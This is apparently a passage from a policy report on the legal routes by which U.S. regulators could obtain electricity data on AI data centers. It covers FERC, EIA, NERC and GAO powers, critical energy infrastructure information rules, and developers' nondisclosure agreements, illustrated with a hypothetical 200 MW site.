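FERC's June 2026 orders on large loads come close to that line. According to Wilson and Li, FERC claims exclusive authority over the studies and network upgrades needed to provide transmission service for these customers, but leaves the terms of retail sales, the choice of retail supplier and the siting of projects to the states. FERC's *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026) cites a filing by Tri-State, a western power cooperative, that FERC had rejected for exceeding the commission's jurisdiction.

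The act gives FERC five powers to collect information:

| Section | From whom | What FERC can get | Purpose | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | Participants in wholesale markets, except for ERCOT transactions | Prices and availability of wholesale power and transmission | Price transparency | The public, unless release would harm the market or system security |
| 301 | Public utilities | Access to their property, accounts and records | Administering the act | Staff may not divulge what they find unless FERC or a court directs it |
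| 304 | Public utilities | Regular and special reports, with answers to specific questions | Administering the act | FERC publishes many of these reports |
| 307 | Any person or entity | Records and testimony, by subpoena | Enforcement, rulemaking, proposing legislation, or learning about wholesale sales and interstate transmission | State commissions or the public, if FERC chooses |
| 311 | Anyone who generates, transmits, distributes or sells electricity | Ownership, capacity, output, rates and contracts | Proposing legislation | Congress receives the results |

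Section 220, in the U.S. Code's *Electricity market transparency rules*, covers data on wholesale prices and available power, so it does not cover the sample site's consumption.

Sections 301 and 304 are more useful, and utilities are used to complying with them. Section 301 gives FERC's agents "free access" to a public utility's records, and section 304 lets FERC demand answers to any question on which it needs information. But the act's definition of "public utility" leaves out government-owned utilities, most utilities in ERCOT, and cooperatives that either borrow under a federal rural electrification program or sell less than 4 million MWh a year. Three campuses like the sample site would use 3.94 million MWh a year, so a cooperative that served only them would still be exempt.

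Section 307 is broader, because its text in the U.S. Code lets FERC investigate any "person, electric utility, transmitting utility, or other entity," and the exemption for city-owned utilities and cooperatives applies to a different part of the act. FERC could therefore subpoena a city-owned utility or the shell company. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Prison and contempt of court are the real threats, because the sample site at full load spends $1,000 on electricity every six minutes at $50 per megawatt-hour.

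FERC would still need one of the purposes in the table. If the site were in PJM, FERC could say it was checking whether utilities had built the right upgrades for large loads and charged the right customers for them, which fits well with its June orders. A suspicion that someone at the site is training a dangerous model does not fit any of the purposes.

Section 311 appears to offer a way around the divide between federal and state jurisdiction. It directs FERC to investigate electricity "whether or not otherwise subject to the jurisdiction of the Commission," and expressly includes city-owned systems. It also covers generation "however produced," so FERC could apparently ask about the turbines at a campus with no grid connection. The section lists contracts for service to industrial customers but does not mention consumption, so for a site on the grid, FERC would have to argue that meter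 readings are information about a sale.

Section 311's limit on purpose is a bigger obstacle, because FERC may investigate under it only to gather information for recommending legislation, and it must report the results to Congress. A one-time study of how AI campuses use power would qualify, but monitoring one campus every month probably would not. A company might also dispute whether FERC is the right agency, because in 1977 Congress gave FERC only some of its predecessor's functions and gave the rest to the Secretary of Energy.

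### NERC's data requests

Section 215 of the act gives FERC authority over all users, owners and operators of the bulk power system, but only for reliability. This authority covers city-owned utilities and cooperatives, and it applies in Texas. A FERC regulation, 18 CFR 39.2, requires all users, owners and operators to give FERC, NERC and NERC's regional bodies the information needed to carry out section 215. Under its own rules, NERC can send a mandatory data request to companies on its registry after a 45-day comment period and a vote by its board.

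The sample site's shell company will not be on the registry until the new rules for computational loads take effect, but its utility is probably already on it. NERC could ask utilities for a year of readings from every computing site above 50 MW if it needed them to study sudden changes in load. The maximum penalty for violating section 215 is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, far more than FERC's fine for ignoring a subpoena. An AI regulator would probably have to ask FERC for the readings, because NERC's rules require it to keep them confidential.

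FERC would not treat an AI developer as a utility just because it had registered. Under U.S. Code section 201(b), complying with a reliability order does not bring a company under FERC's jurisdiction for any other purpose.

### The EIA's power over major energy consumers

The broadest power belongs to the Secretary of Energy, who delegates it to the EIA. Section 772 of title 15 of the U.S. Code covers anyone "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption." The agency can order such a company to file reports or answer specific questions, under oath if it wishes. It can also issue subpoenas, inspect business premises and copy the records from which a company compiled its figures. If it asked the sample site to report how much electricity went to training and how much to inference, it could ask to see the logs behind the answer.

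This power covers the gaps left by state commissions. City-owned utilities and cooperatives already report to the EIA on Form 861, and a campus with its own turbines is still an energy consumer. However, Section 772 does not define "major." A 200 MW campus would surely qualify, but the operator of a 6 MW cluster might argue that it does not.

The penalties are small for an operator of a 200 MW campus. The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation and a fine of up to $5,000 for a willful violation, before adjustments for inflation. But the Attorney General can also ask a court to order the company to answer, and ignoring that order would be contempt.

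The EIA has a related power under section 796, which defines energy information to include consumption and "corporate structure and proprietary relationships." Such information could help identify the people behind a shell company. But according to the U.S. Code's *Reporting of energy information*, the agency's rules under this section can require reports from energy producers, pipelines and distributors above the retail level. A data center is none of these, so section 772 is a better fit.

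The agency can collect answers more easily than it can share them. Under the U.S. Code, it may share trade secrets collected under section 772 with other people who carry out the same energy law, or use them in proceedings under that law. AI oversight is not among the law's purposes. Section 796 has a looser rule, which lets the Attorney General, the Federal Trade Commission and a few other agencies receive confidential answers when they need them for their own duties. An AI regulator is not on that list, so Congress would have to add one or assign AI oversight to an agency already on it.

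### When the EIA promises confidentiality

The EIA can also restrict its own use and release of the data it collects. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA), first passed in 2002 and reenacted in 2018, applies when an agency collects data for statistical purposes only and pledges to keep it confidential. The agency then may not use identifiable answers for regulation or law enforcement, or release them under the Freedom of Information Act, unless the company consents. An employee who willfully discloses an identifiable answer can face up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

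The EIA proposes to give this protection to answers on its new data-center survey, Form EIA-872. If the sample site reported 1,314 GWh, the agency could add the figure to a national total, but it could not give the figure to an AI regulator or tell the regulator that the site's report looked false.

The pledge is well justified because companies are more likely to answer honestly if their answers cannot be used against them. It protects only the agency's copy of the data, so another agency can still use its own powers to demand the utility's meter readings, which remain ordinary business records. The EIA does not have to make the pledge for every survey; for example, it publishes data on individual power plants.

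### The 2024 cryptocurrency-mining survey

The EIA has tried once to use section 772 in a hurry. In January 2024 it wanted cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use monthly for six months. The price of Bitcoin had risen by about half in three months, which encouraged more mining, and cold weather was straining the grid.

Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions normally has to invite public comment for 60 days and then get approval from the Office of Management and Budget. The office can approve a survey for up to 180 days without this wait if the delay is reasonably likely to cause public harm. The EIA asked for emergency approval on January 24 and got it two days later. Its survey, Form EIA-862, was mandatory and covered miners' sites, electricity use and mining machines.

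On February 22, the Texas Blockchain Council, a trade association, and Riot Platforms, a mining company, sued the Department of Energy in federal court in Waco. They argued that there was no emergency and that the EIA had skipped steps the law required. Judge Alan Albright issued a temporary restraining order the next day. He found that the plaintiffs were likely to win their argument that there was no emergency. He also found that the survey threatened them with harm a later ruling could not undo, including compliance costs they could not recover from the government and the disclosure of proprietary information.

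The parties settled on March 1. The EIA ended the survey, agreed to destroy the answers it had received, and promised a 60-day comment period for any replacement. The government also paid $2,199.45 toward the plaintiffs' legal expenses.

The dispute was about procedure, so no court decided whether mining is "major energy consumption" or how much the EIA may ask about the machines on a site. The case is therefore weak evidence against a survey of AI facilities, though it may help explain the EIA's caution with data centers. The EIA told Senator Warren that the standing clearance it used for the 2026 pilots allows only voluntary surveys. For Form EIA-872, it has allowed 60 days for comment.

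Under the ten-person rule, the EIA could also move faster by sending one utility an order about one campus without approval from the Office of Management and Budget. It would need that approval if it sent the same questions to ten or more companies within a year.

### Defense Production Act surveys

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President collect information about industries that matter to national defense, and the Commerce Department uses it to run surveys. Anyone who willfully refuses to answer can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. The answers are confidential unless the President decides that withholding them would be against the interest of national defense, so a President could allow an AI regulator to see them.

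Commerce proposed using this power for AI in September 2024, following an executive order by President Biden. Companies would have had to file quarterly reports if they planned a training run above 10²⁶ operations or had a computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. If the sample site were full of H100s, it could do about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, just over the threshold. The reports would have covered computing rather than electricity, so the government would have received the capacity figure that overseers now have to estimate from megawatts.

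President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and Commerce did not finalize the proposal. Section 705 does not depend on that order, so Commerce could use a new survey to collect interval readings from AI sites, as long as that part of the act was in force. Congress renews it for limited periods.

### Congressional subpoenas and the GAO

A congressional committee can subpoena records from a utility, a grid operator or an AI developer, regardless of how authority over electricity is divided between federal and state regulators. The committee needs a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to pass a law on AI training. It may give the records to a regulator or publish them. Contempt of Congress carries up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, so the threat is weaker when the administration sides with the company.

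Congress can also work through the Comptroller General, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The U.S. Code lets him request records from major energy consumers if the request relates to energy matters, such as demand, costs or environmental impacts. If a company refuses, he can issue a subpoena, but only after a congressional committee passes a resolution that names the company and explains why the subpoena is needed.

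Unlike the EIA's powers, the GAO's power includes a broad right to share the data. The GAO must give even trade secrets to other federal agencies that request them for official use, in a way that preserves their confidentiality. A federal AI regulator would qualify as a recipient without a change in the law, but a state regulator would not.

### Laws written for AI

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require safety documents and reports of serious incidents from developers of the most advanced models. Neither law requires a developer to hand over a site's electricity records.

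The European Union's AI Act covers some electricity data. Developers of general-purpose models must document the computation used in training and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption," and give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duty applies to models sold in the EU even if the developer trained them elsewhere.

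These figures describe a model rather than a site, so if the developer trained a model at the sample site and two other campuses, the documentation could give one total for all three. A developer that does not know the energy use may also estimate it from the computing resources used. Such an estimate cannot be used to check the developer's claims about computing, because it comes from the same numbers.

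### A route to one year of interval data

Suppose the sample site is in a part of Texas with retail competition, and a state AI regulator wants the site's 35,040 interval readings for 2027. ERCOT already has the readings because it uses them to settle accounts, and it is answerable to the state commission under Texas law. The most direct lawful way to get them is therefore probably a letter from the commission to ERCOT. The commission would need the meter's account number, which the wires company can match to the site's address. It would not need a subpoena or the developer's help.

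The commission needs a purpose of its own, and it has at least two good ones. The readings bear directly on its ongoing redesign of transmission charges for large loads and on its rules for refunding the security they post.

A challenge is most likely when the commission hands the readings to the AI regulator. Texas law treats meter data as the customer's property, so the shell company could object that the commission may use its data only to regulate electricity. The objection would be much stronger if the commission had asked for the readings only as a favor to the AI regulator. The company could also raise constitutional limits on government demands for records. A state law naming the AI regulator as a permitted recipient would answer most of the statutory objection. The regulator could also ask the shell company for consent, perhaps as a condition of a permit or subsidy.

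Getting the readings takes more steps if the site is served by a city-owned utility outside retail competition, because ERCOT may have only a total for the whole utility. The Department of Energy could then order the utility to supply the readings under section 772, without a CIPSEA pledge. The shell company might argue that interval readings are trade secrets because a competitor could use them to tell how heavily the site's chips were working. If the readings were trade secrets, the department could keep them for its own energy work but could not pass them to an AI regulator.

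A federal AI regulator could avoid that dispute by going through the GAO, but this would require a committee vote if the company refused the first request. The resolution would have to name the company, so the developer might learn of the inquiry before the subpoena arrived.

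## Critical energy infrastructure information rules

An AI regulator that asked for engineering files on the grid around the sample site would find many marked "CEII," for critical energy/electric infrastructure information. The federal government uses this label to keep details of the energy system from anyone planning to attack it. The label bars public access to a record, but it is a much smaller obstacle for another government body.

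### From September 2001 to section 215A

On October 11, 2001, a month after the September 11 attacks, FERC closed public access to maps and other documents detailing energy facilities. FERC's *Critical Energy Infrastructure Information* (2003) explains that staff closed whole categories without reading each document, which affected tens of thousands of documents. Anyone who wanted one had to request it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the main federal public-records law.

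FOIA did not let FERC share a document selectively, because an agency may not consider why a person wants a document or restrict what the person does with it, and it must give everyone what it gives one requester. FERC could therefore either refuse a transmission map to an engineer with a good reason to see it or release the map to everyone. Its 2003 rule also let it give the engineer the map under a nondisclosure agreement.

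At first, FERC relied on FOIA's existing exemptions to withhold these documents, though some state regulators and press groups doubted that the exemptions applied. Congress largely settled the matter in December 2015 by adding section 215A to the Federal Power Act, which gives the information its own exemption. FERC's *Regulations Implementing FAST Act Section 61003* (2016) combined the old and new protections in a single regulation, 18 CFR 388.113.

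### The definition

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Critical Energy/Electric Infrastructure Information (CEII)* (2020) contains two overlapping definitions. The older one applies to all kinds of energy infrastructure, including gas pipelines. To qualify, information must meet every one of these conditions:

1. It is "specific engineering, vulnerability, or detailed design information" about existing or proposed critical infrastructure.
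2. It gives details about producing, moving or distributing energy.
3. It could help someone plan an attack on critical infrastructure.
4. FOIA exempts it from mandatory disclosure.
5. It does more than give the infrastructure's general location.

Critical infrastructure means systems and assets whose loss would harm security, the economy, public health, or public safety. FERC refused in 2003 to set a minimum size because destroying a small facility can seriously affect a larger system.

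The newer definition, from section 215A, covers information "related to critical electric infrastructure," which means important parts of the bulk power system. It does not require engineering detail, and FERC has acknowledged that it may include information the older definition leaves out. But information meets the newer definition only if FERC or the Secretary of Energy designates it. The Department of Energy's *Critical Electric Infrastructure Information; New Administrative Procedures* (2020) sets out the department's own procedure for doing so.

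Most records of the sample site fall outside both definitions because they have not been submitted to FERC. FERC stated in 2016 that information a company has never submitted to it is not CEII under its rules, even if the company considers it to be. A meter reading in the utility's database or a ramp schedule in an interconnection file therefore does not have this federal protection. Neither does a file that FERC staff view in a NERC database but do not download.

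Grid operators have their own rules for sensitive system information, and some use almost the same name as the federal category, such as "ERCOT critical energy infrastructure information." In 2016, the grid operators for New England and the central states asked FERC to let grid operators share CEII under the confidentiality terms in their tariffs (their FERC-approved terms of service). PJM objected that the proposal was too broad. FERC agreed with PJM that the industry's existing arrangements were good enough and left them unchanged. An overseer who finds a CEII label on a grid operator's file should check who applied it. If the grid operator did, the restrictions come from its own rules and contracts, and section 215A may not apply.

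### From marking to appeal

Suppose the sample site's utility files a diagram of the site's substation with FERC. The utility marks the pages it wants protected, explains how they meet the definition, proposes how long the protection should last and, where practicable, supplies a redacted version for the public. FERC then keeps the diagram out of its public files without deciding whether the claim is correct.

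FERC normally decides whether the diagram is CEII only when someone requests it or FERC itself considers releasing it. FERC's CEII Coordinator gives the utility at least five business days to comment and then applies the definition. In 2016, FERC was receiving more than 7,000 CEII documents and about 200 requests a year. The Hydropower Reform Coalition wanted a way for the public to have a claim reviewed at filing, but FERC said that reviewing documents nobody had requested would be too much work. One request can cover several documents, but with so few requests, FERC probably never checks most claims.

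A designation lasts up to five years, and FERC can renew it. After the period ends, FERC still keeps the file secret until the Coordinator removes the designation. A diagram filed in 2027 could still be secret in 2040 simply because nobody had asked for it.

An academic who wants the diagram must explain in writing what work depends on it, why other information would not do, and how long they need it. The Coordinator weighs that need against the diagram's sensitivity. The academic must also sign an agreement to use the diagram only for the stated purpose, discuss it only with authorized recipients, and return or destroy it on request. FERC has a version of the agreement for the news media, though journalists will often have little use for a document they are not allowed to publish.

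Participants in a FERC proceeding have a shorter route. They can sign a protective agreement and ask the company that filed the document for a copy, which the company must supply within five business days if nobody objects. An AI regulator that joined a case about large loads could use this route.

If the Coordinator refuses a request, the requester has 20 business days to appeal to FERC's General Counsel, who normally has another 20 to decide. The requester can then go to federal district court, where the judge examines the disputed documents in private. The utility can also appeal if FERC plans to remove a designation.

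### Five records of the sample site

The table assumes that FERC has each record in its files. The two "yes" answers follow from FERC's decisions on similar records. The answers on requested power and interval data come from applying the definition to records that fit it less clearly.

| Record | CEII? |
|---|---|
| Street address | No, with rare exceptions |
| Requested power, 200 MW | Probably not |
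| One-line diagram of the substation | Yes |
| Power-flow model with the load at each bus | Yes |
| A year of interval data | Open to dispute |

**Address.** Since its 2003 rule, FERC has excluded from CEII any information that gives only a facility's location, and its 2016 order confirmed that a name or general location is normally not CEII. A company can ask for an exception but must explain why the information is not already public. FERC's example is a spare transformer in storage, whose location may be secret, unlike that of a transformer in use, which anyone can see. The exception would be hard to claim for the sample site, a group of very large buildings with a deed on file. A detailed site plan may be CEII, however, because in 2003 FERC classed as CEII any drawing of a gas facility that labels specific buildings, such as the control center.

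**Requested power.** A figure of 200 MW contains no design details and describes a customer rather than the grid. The utility could still argue that the figure is "related to" the substation under the newer definition, because an attacker could use it to learn how much load would disconnect if the substation failed. That argument is weak for one site but stronger for a list of every large customer by substation, which could help an attacker find places where a single equipment failure might disconnect as much load as was lost in Virginia in 2024.

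A **one-line diagram** uses single lines to show how a substation's transformers, breakers and cables connect, so an attacker could use it to work out which piece of equipment to disable. The closest FERC decision concerns Form 715, an annual report on transmission planning. Some companies argued in 2003 that parts of the form gave only locations, but FERC held that the maps and diagrams were CEII because they show how facilities relate to one another. The decision was about diagrams of whole transmission systems, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a detailed drawing of one substation.

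A **power-flow model** is a computer file that planners use to calculate how electricity would move through the grid. It lists the lines, the generators and the load at each bus. FERC's instructions require utilities with networked lines of 100 kilovolts or more to file Form 715, including their models, by April 1 each year. FERC's filing guide classes everything in the form except the contact page as CEII, and FERC's *Form No. 715 Data* says the public has not had open access to the form since the October 2001 order.

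Of the five records, planning models would probably help an overseer most in finding unknown sites. A new 200 MW load at one bus would stand out, and comparing models from two years would show when planners began to expect it. But the loads in a planning model are assumptions about the future, and the bus may be named after the substation rather than the customer.

**Interval data.** The utility could argue that a year of readings shows when the site draws the most power, and so when an attack on its supply would disturb the grid most. But the readings don't describe the equipment, and the pattern of one year's training runs is a poor guide to the next year's. In the 2016 proceeding, Peak Reliability, which then monitored most of the western grid, suggested setting time limits for whole categories of CEII, such as "transmission facility and load status and measurements." FERC declined to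 designate by category, so a claim for load measurements has to succeed on its own facts. The question should rarely come up, because a customer's interval readings normally stay with the utility or grid operator. The shell company would probably have more success claiming the readings as trade secrets.

### Security and over-designation

FERC's original case for secrecy relied on warnings from 2002. A federal threat-assessment center had listed energy among the most attractive targets for terrorists, and newspapers reported that the FBI had found online searches about American power and gas facilities routed through Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and Pakistan. The American Library Association responded that insiders, who do not need public files, carry out an estimated 70 percent of attacks on infrastructure. Press groups added that reporters had used such documents to expose dangerous pipelines.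 FERC was unwilling to wait for proof that an attack was likely.

FERC's argument is the more convincing one for substation diagrams and power-flow models. An outsider cannot easily get the same information by looking at the grid, and even if insiders are behind most attacks, outsiders are behind the rest. FERC's case is much weaker for names, locations and sizes. It accepted this for locations in 2003, after checking the internet and concluding that a terrorist could find most energy infrastructure from public sources.

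FERC has also admitted that some of the documents it closed to the public in 2001 contained no CEII. FERC (2007) later limited which portions of its forms and reports it defines as containing CEII. In 2016, Arizona Public Service, a utility, joined a western advisory body in asking for clearer criteria so that companies would not mark too much material as CEII. FERC thought the existing definitions were clear enough.

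Industry trade associations asked FERC to presume that all information about compliance with reliability standards is CEII. That presumption could have made the data that large computing sites submit under NERC's new standards secret from the start. FERC refused because the proposal could have covered all infrastructure information, "whether critical or not." It also rejected a pipeline company's request for designations that last as long as the pipeline.

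The incentives favor marking too much as CEII. FERC's rule provides sanctions for FERC staff who deliberately disclose CEII without permission, but none for a company that marks a harmless page. The evidence above doesn't measure how often companies mark documents wrongly. Measuring that would require a reviewer to apply the definition to a random sample of marked filings.

### What another government body can see

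Section 215A of the Federal Power Act exempts CEII from FOIA and overrides state and local public-records laws. If FERC gave a state AI regulator a power-flow model that FERC had designated as CEII, a resident could not use the state's records law to get a copy. Protection is less certain for a document that a company has marked as CEII but FERC has not yet reviewed. Tacoma Power, a city-owned utility, worried that it could not claim the exemption for such a document, and FERC advised public bodies in that position to consult its CEII Coordinator.

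The rules make access much easier for other agencies. An employee of a federal AI regulator could ask FERC's staff for the model directly, without the detailed statement of need that an academic has to write. A division director can approve the request. The employee must sign an agreement to protect the model as FERC does and to refer any requests for it back to FERC. The rule also lets FERC release CEII that other federal agencies need for their own responsibilities, so the regulator's request would not have to concern grid reliability.

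A state AI regulator would depend more on FERC's discretion. FERC may share CEII with state authorities on its own initiative, under a nondisclosure agreement, or the state can file a request and show that it needs the information. Congress has the strongest position, because nothing in section 215A allows anyone to withhold information from a congressional committee or the Comptroller General.

The American Public Power Association argued that companies will volunteer less information if FERC shares what they submit. FERC answered that it has to weigh a company's preference for secrecy against its own duties. Section 215A does not require utilities to share CEII, so a regulator would need a separate power to demand a file that FERC does not have. But the section also does not make CEII status a ground for refusing a valid order.

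The regulator could publish some of what it learned. Under FERC's 2016 order, an analysis based on CEII is not automatically CEII, provided that it does not reveal the protected information or let readers work it out. A count of the sites above 200 MW in PJM's region would probably pass that test, but a table of the substations that serve them probably would not.

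## Nondisclosure agreements and commercial confidentiality

Developers rely mainly on nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) to keep secret the name of the company behind a site and the amount of power it wants. Before describing a project, they ask mayors, development agencies and utilities to sign one. CEII rules rarely protect either fact.

### Shell companies, code names and NDAs

The shell company's name goes on the deed and the applications. Quartz (2026) reports that a company called Willowbend Capital submitted permit applications for Google, whose name did not appear in the public filings. Projects often also have a code name. Route Fifty (2025) reports that in Hermantown, Minnesota, consultants and officials exchanged hundreds of pages of letters and emails about "Project Loon," some more than a year old by the time the public saw them. FOX 9's *Minnesota data centers* identifies the developer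 as Google.

A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) prevents people who know which company is behind a data center from naming it. The Minnesota Star Tribune found that the city of North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to an NDA five minutes after the developer Oppidan emailed to ask for one. The city's community development director signed it, and after that nobody at the city could name the technology company that might use the data center.

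Nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with data center companies often cover electricity. Uphaus reports in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that NDAs around Fredericksburg, Virginia, often kept a project's size and its energy and water demand secret. Quartz adds that NDAs can last for years and often require the local government to limit the release of records.

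Officials who refuse to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) may learn nothing. Spotlight PA (2026) describes how High, an elected official in Pennsylvania, turned down an NDA from the power company Talen and never got his meeting. He found out months later that Talen had wanted to talk about a data center.

At the sample site, the shell company would probably sign a separate NDA with the utility. It could cover the 200 MW request, the ramp schedule and the name of the AI developer, if the utility knows it.

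### How common the agreements are

Virginia has the most complete count of localities with NDAs. Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and his student Viktor Newby sent public-records requests to every locality in the state with an existing or proposed data center. University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury* reports that 25 of 31 localities had at least one NDA with a data-center company. Tom's Guide's *States are starting to ban the secrecy behind AI data centers* reports the researchers' warning that the true number could be higher. They counted localities, so the figure does not show what share of projects had an NDA.

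NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states and found that in a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with apparent shell companies. In Wisconsin, four of seven major pending projects involved NDAs, according to WPR. Officials kept the other three quiet too. In DeForest, they worked for months on a $12 billion proposal before announcing it, which suggests that banning NDAs would not by itself end the secrecy.

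Some counts of NDAs come without a total to compare them with. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 NDAs signed by elected officials, covering other large projects as well as data centers. Spotlight PA found at least eight in Pennsylvania. Many municipalities there have not signed one, which Bonds called a good thing, according to the Sun-Gazette (2026).

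Data-center nondisclosure agreements may be less common in Wyoming. McFarland (2026) interviewed local leaders in the state's main data-center areas for *Wyoming Local Officials Say They Never Signed Data Center Nondisclosure Agreements*, and all of them said they had never signed one. Their statements are weaker evidence than a search of the files.

All of these counts concern government officials. Privately owned utilities do not have to answer public-records requests, so nobody has a comparable figure for their NDAs, which matter most for electricity records.

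### The developers' reasons

Land prices are a good reason for secrecy early in a project. Jonathon Cotter of the Minnesota Chamber of Commerce told legislators that asking prices can rise quickly once owners know who the buyer is, FOX 9 reported. The risk is especially high for a campus that needs several parcels, because the last owner to sell can hold out for far more than the land is worth. This reason no longer applies once the developer has bought the land, but many NDAs remain in force after that.

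Developers also want to keep rivals from learning their plans. Saxena (2026), in *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?*, quotes Stacie McDonald, whose firm helps developers communicate with residents. She says they want to protect the names of possible tenants, the financing and the engineering plans. Local governments have a similar interest, since they compete with other towns and want to negotiate in private, according to News From The States' *Want an AI data center in your city?*

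David Cuillier, who directs a freedom-of-information project at the University of Florida, replies that secrecy gives developers an advantage as they shop from county to county for the best deal. Each county negotiates without knowing what the others have offered. McDonald herself calls data-center projects the "worst kept secret ever," because construction workers tell the whole town. By then, though, officials may already have agreed to tax breaks.

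Security is the weakest reason for hiding a site's name and size. Anyone can see a 200 MW campus from the road, and CEII rules already protect the substation drawings an attacker would want.

Developers have a fair case for keeping electricity figures from competitors, but not from a regulator that can protect them.

### Customer confidentiality and redacted contracts

Even without an NDA, the utility's tariff (the published terms on which it serves customers) or the state's privacy rules would usually forbid it to release the sample site's readings without the customer's consent. These rules generally make exceptions for the state commission and for disclosures that the law requires. The customer here is the shell company, so the AI developer could not give consent by itself.

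Large customers often negotiate a special contract, which departs from the utility's standard rates and usually needs the commission's approval. The utility files a complete copy for the commission and a redacted one for the public. In October 2025, DTE Electric asked Michigan's commission to approve contracts for a data center of about 1,400 MW that Oracle and OpenAI planned to use. The customer was Green Chile Ventures. DTE disclosed the size of the load but redacted many commercial terms, and the state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, objected to the secrecy. The commission approved the contracts that December without a contested hearing, in which outside parties could have questioned witnesses and asked for the complete text.

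An overseer would lose little if a utility redacted only the price, but much more if it redacted the contracted capacity, the ramp schedule or the guarantor's name.

Utilities also publish usage totals for groups of customers, under aggregation rules designed to protect individual customers' usage data. Regulators in Illinois and Colorado have used a "15/15 rule", which requires that a group contain at least 15 customers and that none account for more than 15 percent of its usage. The sample site uses 1,314 GWh a year, so it could appear only in a group that uses at least 8,760 GWh a year, an average of 1,000 MW. In a rural area, reaching that total could require combining several counties.

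A missing total for a thinly populated ZIP code suggests that one customer dominates electricity use there. If the utility publishes the county's total and the figures for all the other ZIP codes, a reader can calculate the missing number by subtraction. A careful publisher therefore withholds a second ZIP code's total as well.

### Trade secrets in public-records law

Once an agency has the readings, anyone can ask for them under public-records law. The federal law, FOIA, exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtained from someone else. For 45 years, when a company had been required to submit information, courts mostly allowed agencies to withhold it only if its release would probably cause substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in the future.

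The Supreme Court rejected the competitive-harm requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store received in food stamp payments. The Court held that information is confidential at least when it is "both customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Three justices would also have required that disclosure cause genuine harm to the owner's business.

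The sample site's interval readings would probably meet the majority's test if a federal agency had promised to protect them. The 200 MW figure might fail it if the developer had announced the site's size in a press release. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires an agency to foresee harm from release before withholding a record, but courts have disagreed about what counts as harm to confidential business information.

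State laws on withholding commercial information differ. Texas generally requires specific factual evidence that release would cause substantial competitive harm. An agency that wants to withhold a record must normally ask the state attorney general for a ruling, and the company can submit its own arguments. The case for withholding would be stronger for last month's interval readings than for an annual total from five years ago. Some records have separate exemptions, such as the one Senate Bill 6 gives to customer data that ERCOT collects.

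A company's electricity use can lose its value as a commercial secret. Google long refused to publish its figure for competitive reasons, but in September 2011 it disclosed that it had used about 2.26 million MWh in 2010, an average of 258 MW. The figure covered the whole company, so outsiders still could not tell how much any one data center used.

The figures for xAI's plant in Southaven covered a single site. They became public when the NAACP's lawyers requested the emails in which a consultant had given the state the turbines' ratings.

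A dispute over water came closer to testing the trade-secret argument in court. After a district attorney ordered the city of The Dalles, Oregon, to release Google's water use, the city sued *The Oregonian* in 2021 to block the release, arguing that the figures were a trade secret. The city gave up the case in December 2022. The records showed that Google had used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's total. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether a utility reading for one data center can be a trade secret.

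### When a regulator demands the file

A private contract cannot cancel a duty that the law imposes on one of its parties. If the state commission orders the sample site's utility to produce the interconnection file, the utility cannot refuse because it promised the shell company secrecy. Most NDAs say as much, with an exception for disclosures "required by law." Nor can a government body usually escape a public-records law by signing an NDA. A Florida appeals court held in 2009 that a public record does not become private because an official promised to keep it so. (A statute can do what a contract cannot: CIPSEA, for example, restricts what the EIA may do with answers to its surveys.)

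But this argument applies only when whoever demands the records has the authority to do so. An AI regulator without that authority could only request them, and the utility would breach its contract by agreeing. Even a grid operator can have this problem, so PJM now requires utilities' NDAs to let the utilities share customer data with PJM.

NDAs also discourage tips. A utility engineer who notices that a supposed warehouse draws 200 MW around the clock may say nothing for fear of a lawsuit. Federal law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. But using 200 MW is legal, so the engineer might have no violation to report.

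A notice clause requires the utility to tell the developer about a demand for records, often before complying, so that the developer can object. Federal agencies also generally notify a company before releasing records it has marked confidential. In either case, the developer learns that someone is investigating the site and may ask a court to narrow the demand or block the release, which can take months.

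Warning the developer does less damage when the regulator wants old utility records, such as last year's meter readings, because the utility holds them and the developer cannot change them. But the developer could lose or alter its own computing logs, or move a planned training run to another site. A regulator worried about this could ask for the readings of every site above 50 MW, so that the notice would not reveal which site it suspects.

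If the developer objects, a judge or commission can often resolve the objection with a **protective order**, which lets the parties to a case read confidential material under certain conditions. Suppose an AI regulator joins a commission case about the sample site's special contract. Its lawyers and experts would promise in writing to use the contract only in that case and to return or destroy it afterward. The order may restrict the most sensitive pages to outside lawyers and experts so that competitors' staff can't read them. The regulator could learn the contracted capacity this way, but it would need the commission's permission or a separate order to use the number in its own investigation.

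A judge can also inspect the disputed pages without showing them to the party that wants them. In a FOIA lawsuit, the agency usually first lists each item it withheld and the reason. If the utility claimed that all 40 pages of the contract were secret, the judge could read them and release the capacity and dates but not the price.

### Limits on NDAs in 2026

The largest developers have begun to give up NDAs with officials. Saxena reports that Microsoft stopped using them with local governments in March 2026, Amazon followed in October, and OpenAI made a similar pledge in November, with an exception for confidential business information. The pledges do not always cover agreements signed by partners or contractors. At the sample site, the landlord's shell company could ask for an NDA even if the AI developer had renounced them.

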